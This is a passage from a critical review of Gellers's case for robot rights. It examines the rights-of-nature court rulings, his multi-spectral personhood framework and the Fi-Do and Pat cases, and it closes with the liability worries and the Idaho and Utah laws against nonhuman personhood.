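Premise 4 is also the most vulnerable part of the argument. People have altered most large rivers, but a river still differs from the dam across it, even if some cases in between are hard to classify. And if manufactured things do belong to the environment, so do landfill sites and oil slicks. New Materialism makes it harder to single out intelligent machines, because if all matter can act, so can gravel. Gellers partly accepts this, saying that agency can no longer decide who counts as a person and that the law should look to the context instead. But a judge choosing between a river and a mine needs a reason to prefer one, and the fact that both are part of the environment does not provide that reason.

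### Rivers and glaciers in court

Gellers compares four rulings in favour of nature. The earliest came from Ecuador, where a provincial government was widening a road and letting rocks fall into the Vilcabamba River. The debris narrowed the channel and sped up the current, which caused erosion and floods. Richard Frederick Wheeler and Eleanor Geer Huddle sued, citing the rights that the constitution gives to nature. In March 2011 the provincial court in Loja granted an injunction and held the government liable, the first time any court had upheld such rights. The judges quoted a politician's speech that quoted Leopold's maxim, so ecocentric ethics entered their reasoning.

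In Colombia, illegal mining and logging along the Atrato River were polluting the water of Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities and harming their children. The communities sued, using a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. Other tribunals turned them down, but the Constitutional Court ruled for them in 2016. The court relied on "biocultural rights", the rights of ethnic communities to look after their territories under their own laws and customs. It recognised the river as a subject of rights and ordered the state and the communities to share its guardianship. Illegal mining on the river continued after the ruling.

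The two Indian rulings came from the High Court of Uttarakhand in 2017. Mohammad Salim, a resident of Haridwar, had brought a public interest case over mining and stone crushing on the banks of the Ganges, as Etemaad Daily reported. He also complained that two state governments had failed to help set up a board to manage the river. On 20 March the judges declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, reasoning that both rivers are sacred to Hindus and sustain the communities along them. They treated the rivers as minors and named three officials as their guardians. Later that year, in a case brought by the lawyer Lalit Miglani, the same two judges extended this status to the Himalayas, glaciers, lakes, forests and the air. One of the judges, Rajiv Sharma, later wrote the 2019 Haryana judgment on animals.

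The Indian rulings matter most to Gellers because the judges wrote that legal personhood could extend to "any entity" if society needed it to. He concludes that the rulings "unequivocally support" recognising intelligent machines on that condition. This is a fair reading, but the support has little to do with ecology. Indian courts had long recognised religious idols, which people make, as legal persons for the sake of worshippers. Gellers also uses social need to explain the treatment of the *Malek Adhel*. By his own account, none of the four courts redefined nature to include the built environment, so none adopted premise 4.

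The Ganges ruling did not stay in force for long. Uttarakhand's government appealed, arguing that it was unclear who would have to compensate flood victims and that the rivers also run through other states, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench. The magazine Down To Earth reported the state's worry that flood victims could sue the rivers' guardians. On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court stayed the ruling, suspending its effect while the appeal was pending. Gellers says in a note that the court overturned the decision and agreed that it was "legally unsustainable", but it was the state that argued this, and a stay does not settle whether the state was right. The ruling, which is the most useful precedent for the robot rights case, has been suspended since before his book appeared.

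Litigation over the Ganges now uses more ordinary legal tools, which don't require the river to be a legal person. In August 2026, Down To Earth (2026) reported a case before India's environmental tribunal that relied on official protection notices, an earlier order, and the public trust doctrine, under which the state holds natural resources on behalf of the public.

The rights of nature have done better elsewhere. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court stopped mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest because the mining violated those rights. The following year, in Estrellita's case, the court applied them to a single animal. Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon, in 2022, and its Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024. The idea has spread to Europe since the book came out, but all the beneficiaries have been parts of nature.

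### How a robot differs from a river

A river supports fish, farms and towns, and those who sue for it often have their own claim to the land around it, whereas a robot is usually a product that somebody owns. In *Consider the Xenobot*, a later conference paper, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj acknowledge that environmental philosophers tend to see manufactured things as harmful, because making them depletes natural resources, using them pollutes, and people eventually throw them away. By Leopold's maxim, these harms count against a robot. An ecocentrist could admit robots to the moral circle and still conclude that there should be fewer of them.

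The objection also rests on more than pollution. In a note, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj concede that deep ecology is a "rather difficult ally" for robots, because deep ecologists extend concern to inanimate things for their naturalness, meaning that they came into being independently of humans. If rivers and mountains qualify because nobody made them, then the examples meant to support including robots give a reason to exclude them.

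Their main reply is that the Anthropocene has made it untenable to treat nature and technology as separate. They also cite the xenobot, a tiny organism that a computer designs and scientists build from frog stem cells. It can move, heal after damage and, in one version, make copies of itself. Xenobots show that people can manufacture something with many of the features of life, which challenges the view that a human origin rules out moral concern. But the example is persuasive because xenobots, unlike delivery robots, are made of living cells.

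Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj had earlier proposed a broader test, under which a manufactured thing deserves concern if people can affect its physical integrity. The delivery robot would pass this test, and so would a toaster, but purely digital things would fail, including most of what people now call AI.

Gellers also appeals to Indigenous thought. His book cites a 2018 essay, *Making Kin with the Machines*, which draws on Indigenous knowledge to include AI in an extended circle of relationships. His paper with Hoły-Łuczaj attributes the idea that machines belong in this circle to a Plains Cree scholar, and reports that members of other Native tribes have responded with anything from qualified support to vehement opposition. A court that took Indigenous views seriously would therefore have to ask whose views to consider. This was clear in the Atrato case, because the communities had themselves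 gone to court to defend the place where they lived.

Stone's reasoning is also hard to extend to robots. He wanted rights for the stream because no human plaintiff's losses covered the damage to it, so in his example nobody had to pay for $7,000 of harm. When a vandal smashes a delivery robot, the owner can usually sue for the cost of repairing or replacing it. A guardian would have no similar uncompensated harm to sue over unless the robot had interests that its owner did not share, and the environmental approach was meant to avoid the question of whether robots have interests.

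Gellers returned to these questions in an exchange with the philosopher Anna Puzio. In *Not Relational Enough?*, Puzio (2024) argued that even relational approaches to robots treat them as separate things that people later form relationships with. On her "eco-relational" approach, animals and technology already shape what humans are and do, so concepts such as autonomy and responsibility have to account for them from the start. "Eco" refers to the Greek word for house, which for Puzio includes robots as well as animals.

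Gellers (2024), in *Not Ecological Enough*, objected that Puzio should have started from a whole ethical system instead of individual concepts. He also thought her approach was not ecological enough to include machines in the moral universe on the basis of their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. In her reply, *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics* (2024), Puzio agreed that robot ethics should be ecologically sound. But she also raised the harm that technologies do to the environment, which is a separate concern from including machines in it. She pointed out that on some definitions anything can count as a relationship, so someone still has to work out which relationships matter morally. She considered Gellers's book an important step but "very vague" on this point, because it is unclear how to apply a framework that considers both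 an entity's properties and its relations.

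## Gellers's framework for judging which robots qualify

In Chapter Five, Gellers asks which robots might qualify for rights, a question his earlier chapters leave open. He first looks for a single test and rejects each candidate. He rejects dignity, for instance, because human rights law treats it as the special worth of human beings, so using it to decide whether anything else counts would be circular. Societal need explains the legal treatment of ships and rivers, but courts tend to respond to it only after the harm has happened, and it lets unelected judges decide what society needs. The tendency to see human traits in things varies too much from person to person to support consistent decisions. If the test were kinship, as in Indigenous traditions that count land or objects as relatives, a court would not know whose tradition to apply.

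Since no single criterion is enough, Gellers proposes weighing many at once, each as a matter of degree, in an approach he calls "multi-spectral". Following Coeckelbergh, he considers an entity's properties as they appear to those who encounter it in a particular social and ecological setting. He does not require the entity to be able to bear duties.

### Six spectra

| Spectrum | What it covers | Kind of personhood |
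|---|---|---|
| Mentality | Consciousness, intentionality and sentience | Psychological |
| Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will | Moral |
| Capacity | The ability to hold rights, burdens and entitlements | Legal |
| Utility | Practical reasons for making the entity a legal person | Legal |
| Contextuality | The entity's place in social life and in an ecosystem, and its relations with others there | Relational |
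| Physicality | What the entity is made of and how it looks to others | Relational |

Gellers presents these spectra in a diagram. Arrows connect the four kinds of personhood, with solid arrows showing strong influence and dotted arrows showing weaker influence. All four sit within a social context, which sits within an ecological one.

Gellers marks the ends of each spectrum with a plus and a minus sign but doesn't define them further. He writes that the criteria can vary in both importance and intensity, but a single line cannot show both. For example, a robot dog might display strong apparent feeling in a setting where nobody thinks apparent feeling matters, and it is unclear which end of the spectrum it would belong at.

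To apply the framework, an observer first chooses whether to assess moral or legal personhood. For moral personhood, the observer asks which properties the robot appears to have, how much each matters in the setting, and how those properties relate to one another and to their surroundings. The answers determine how likely the robot is to have relational personhood, which affects its chances of moral personhood. A robot that qualifies as a moral person is a moral agent if it bears some responsibility separate from that of its programmers and users. Otherwise, it is probably a moral patient. This account of moral personhood is looser than the definition in Chapter Two.

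On the legal route, the observer weighs a robot's capacity and utility in context, and either may be enough. A robot with no mind could therefore qualify on utility alone, as the ship *Malek Adhel* did.

When Gellers adapted Wise's autonomy scale to machines, he imagined a cut-off. In this framework, he says there are no minimum conditions or thresholds on any spectrum. Yet he also writes that a robot may qualify as a legal person if it has "sufficient" capacity or utility. That wording reintroduces a threshold, but he doesn't say where it lies.

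### The critical environmental ethic

The spectra tell an observer what to look at. To guide what people should then do, Gellers sketches a "critical environmental ethic" based on the environmental thought in Chapter Four. Its tenets are roughly these:

1. Nothing exists wholly apart from everything else, and no real line separates natural things from artificial ones.
2. People should give up a human-centred outlook, but accept that humans have a special duty and ability to protect the rest.
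3. Everything vulnerable deserves ethical concern, including groupings that it makes no sense to pull apart, such as a bear and its habitat.
4. Western law and morality must treat Indigenous and other non-Western worldviews as equals.
5. People must pay attention to ecological harm, lived experience, inequality and power.
6. Rights are a human-centred Western tool, but people may still extend them to any entity, drawing on constitutional, Indigenous or ecological law.

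Gellers sums up the ethic by adapting Leopold's maxim. In Gellers's version, a thing is right when it tends to bring inclusion, compassion and resilience to all, and wrong when it does not. These aims also determine which rights a qualifying robot should get.

The first tenet raises the same difficulty about natural and manufactured things as Chapter Four. The third fills a gap in the relational account by giving enslaved people a claim even where the powerful refuse to recognise it, because they are vulnerable to harm whatever the slaveholders think. But vulnerability is a property, so Gellers has solved the problem by bringing back the kind of criterion he wanted to move away from. Vulnerability also doesn't distinguish a delivery robot from the parcel inside it, since both can be damaged.

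### Fi-Do and Pat

Gellers applies the framework to two hypothetical robots. In the first case, an elderly woman who lives alone buys a robot dog and names it Fi-Do. She sees poorly because of cataracts, but she hears well. She talks to Fi-Do all day and cheers up when it barks back or cosies up to her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar steals its expensive charging station, and without it Fi-Do soon stops working. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and, if so, whether the burglar violated them.

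Gellers judges Fi-Do's mentality by how it seems to its owner. She can hear it yelp when it bumps into a wall, so she may have a better sense of its simulated sentience than of its intentionality. Gellers doesn't place Fi-Do on the autonomy spectrum. Contextuality is high because the owner has named the robot, feels close to it, and may count it as part of her household. Gellers also supposes a society whose religions give special value to dogs and technology. He suggests that letting Fi-Do file a claim might have utility by deterring burglars or encouraging people to treat robotic and live animals more humanely.

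These factors favour relational personhood, but Gellers never says whether Fi-Do is a moral or legal person, or whether the burglar violated its rights. He leaves legislators or judges to decide any specific rights. The deterrence argument is also weak, because burglary is already a crime and the woman can already claim for what she lost, so adding a second claimant seems unlikely to deter a burglar.

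The second robot, Pat, is a humanoid sex robot whose lonely owner comes to love it and often takes it out in public. One day on the subway, the owner strikes Pat across the face out of self-pity over failing to perform sexually the evening before. The blow horrifies the other passengers, some of whom think Pat is human until the authorities arrive.

In Pat's case, mentality and autonomy depend on what the owner and the passengers perceive. Contextuality includes the public setting and the owner's relationship with the robot. Under physicality, Gellers lists Pat's silicone, steel and rubber-like plastics, and adds that some Indigenous observers might claim kinship with Pat because they believe spirits inhabit the raw materials. Capacity depends on evidence of mental properties, and utility depends on whether recognising Pat would strengthen norms against domestic violence. Gellers calls the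 owner's conduct "unequivocally unjust", but he again names no kind of personhood that Pat has reached and no right that follows.

He also says this conduct bears on whether Pat is a person, because it was an abuse of power against something vulnerable. That reasoning looks circular, since the blow wrongs Pat only if Pat already has some moral standing. If Pat has none, hitting it may still be wrong because it distresses the passengers, or because someone who hits a lifelike robot may go on to hit people. Those would be reasons for a law against hitting humanoid robots in public, but such a law wouldn't give Pat a right, just as a law against demolishing a historic building doesn't give the building one.

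### A machine without a body

A chatbot, unlike Fi-Do and Pat, has no body that people can stroke or strike. Suppose, in an example not taken from Gellers's book, that a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year, and the company then announces that it will retire the underlying model. His neighbour uses the same model to fill in her tax forms.

On the moral route, the widower perceives considerable mentality because the chatbot remembers his wife's name and writes that it looks forward to their talks, while his neighbour perceives a tool. The chatbot is much more autonomous than Fi-Do because it can work through a problem and explain its answer. It has almost no physicality beyond words on a screen, and in one experiment Gellers cites, people showed more empathy towards a robot with a body than towards one without. Contextuality is high for the widower and low for the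 neighbour. He would probably conclude that the chatbot has relational personhood and is a moral patient, while she would conclude neither.

It is also unclear whether the patient would be the model, the running copy that answers the widower, or the record of their conversations. Retiring the model would affect each differently. The legal route depends largely on utility, and therefore on whose purposes count. Legal personhood could let a guardian argue for preserving the model, but it could also give the company something else to blame when the chatbot does harm.

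### Who decides

The widower and his neighbour could follow Gellers's steps carefully, agree on every fact about the software, and still reach different verdicts. Gellers expects some variation. He writes that the relevant qualities differ from one observer to another and describes his tools as "menus, not quadratic equations".

Courts manage with open-ended tests, but they have more guidance and oversight than Gellers's observer. A judge deciding where a child should live weighs many factors without a fixed minimum for any of them. The judge's stated aim is to serve the child's interests, and a higher court can correct mistakes. Gellers's observer has only the broad aims of the ethic, and much of the evidence consists of perceptions that vary between people. Gellers gave that variation as a reason not to rely on people's tendency to see human traits in things, and adding more factors does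 not remove it.

When the spectra conflict over legal personhood, legislators and judges can settle the matter, even if they decide poorly. Nobody has that authority over moral personhood, and Gellers gives no clear way to show that either the widower or his neighbour is mistaken.

In 2021, *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* asked whether basing robots' moral standing on how humans relate to them moves past human chauvinism or merely puts "a new dress on it". Gellers can reply that he counts nonhumans among the observers to whom an entity's properties appear. But in both of his worked cases, he describes only human perceptions.

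### Liability and human welfare

Kamil Mamak, who reviewed Gellers's book in 2021, separated the legal question from the moral one in another article that year, *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*. He argues that robots could have legal rights because people can in theory do whatever they want with the law. He recalls the story, probably false, that Caligula made his horse a consul, and cites Gellers on ships as an example of law responding to a need. Whether robots *should* have rights is a harder question because it depends on their moral standing. Mamak's point also shows that the utility spectrum rules out very little. If the law can make almost anything a person, we learn very little about a robot from its eligibility for legal personhood.

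Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use robots as liability shields. Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that corporate personhood already protects people in this way. Gellers lists the same effect among the practical benefits of treating companies and ships as persons. This protection would count in a robot's favour on his utility spectrum, but Bryson and her co-authors consider it a reason to refuse robots personhood.

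Companies already try to avoid liability for their machines, even though the machines are not legal persons. The mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot sued its maker, Character.AI. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026), the company argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because the company offered a service. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument in May 2025. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the company could also have argued that the mother had sued the wrong party.

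Some politicians want to go in that direction anyway. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, object to the whole debate. They call it at best "First World philosophical musings" and want ethicists to focus on the people whom machines harm, for instance through biased decisions, exploited labour and loss of privacy. Gellers accuses them of contradicting themselves, but this does not address their complaint about priorities. His ethic comes closer to addressing it because it favours rights that reduce injustice and inequality. But he does not ask, in either of his two worked cases, who assembled the robot, who mined its metals, or what it records about its owner.

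In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argue that the best legal analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which have strengthened capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. This is a serious problem for Gellers because companies are one of his main examples of personhood based on utility.

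The law already recognizes natural personhood for humans and juristic personhood for companies. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that natural personhood requires consciousness, which the architecture of current neural networks makes unlikely. They add that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of frontier AI makes this problem worse. They also oppose juristic personhood for AI and recommend keeping AI under the control of natural persons.

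Gellers would presumably answer that nobody can verify consciousness. But Hoel and Aguirre argue from how the networks are built, which is better evidence than how a chatbot seems to a lonely user. Their point about swarms also applies to the widower's chatbot, because it is hard to say which thing would be the person. Gellers could accept their worries about juristic personhood within his framework by counting a loss of human control as a reason for low utility.

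Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that even an AI with a right to continued existence could lawfully be required to have a reversible off-switch, because the law already balances rights against protection from harm. They do not advocate rights for current systems.

### State laws against nonhuman personhood

Gellers leaves it to legislators and judges to grant legal rights, and legislators in two American states have since refused. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law took effect in July 2022 and does not affect the status of any company, municipality or other legal entity that Idaho recognised before then.

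Utah followed in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* forbids governmental entities, including courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, bodies of water, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and astronomical objects. As Liebman points out, the law defines legal personhood as the rights *and obligations* of an individual or any other legal person. It therefore seems to rule out robot defendants as well as robot claimants, so a Utah court could not treat an AI as the Supreme Court treated the *Malek Adhel*.

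The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional. In May 2025, a trial court dismissed the case as one it could not properly decide, without ruling on whether the law was valid. North Dakota's legislators considered a similar ban in 2023 but passed only a general definition of "person". Missouri's *HB 721* proposed nearly the same list as Utah's.

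The debates that Liebman recounts were mainly about farming and natural resources. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho bill, said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. As an example of the danger from robots, she cited a Texas brothel that she said had planned to give its robot workers rights. Liebman considers the sponsors' examples apocryphal. In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person, which would skip the personhood step in Gellers's chain.

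The laws give Gellers's comparison some political support, since legislators saw animals, nature and AI as candidates for the same status and excluded them together, but they don't show that the three have similar claims to it. Utah's list also includes weather, which nobody would say has as good a claim as a chimpanzee. The Idaho Freedom Foundation argued that the Idaho bill would protect people's right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. This reason for excluding all three concerns owners' interests, and someone could reject it for animals, which can suffer, while accepting it for delivery robots.

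The bill made an exception for companies. Senator Michelle Stennett pointed out that it seemed inconsistent for Idaho to recognise companies as persons and refuse other nonhumans. Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporate personhood. A legal person in Idaho therefore need not be human, and the legislature kept personhood where it was useful. This fits Gellers's account of legal personhood, except that the legislators saw no use in extending it to machines. The exception may also let AI gain personhood indirectly, through companies it operates. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argues that the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies.
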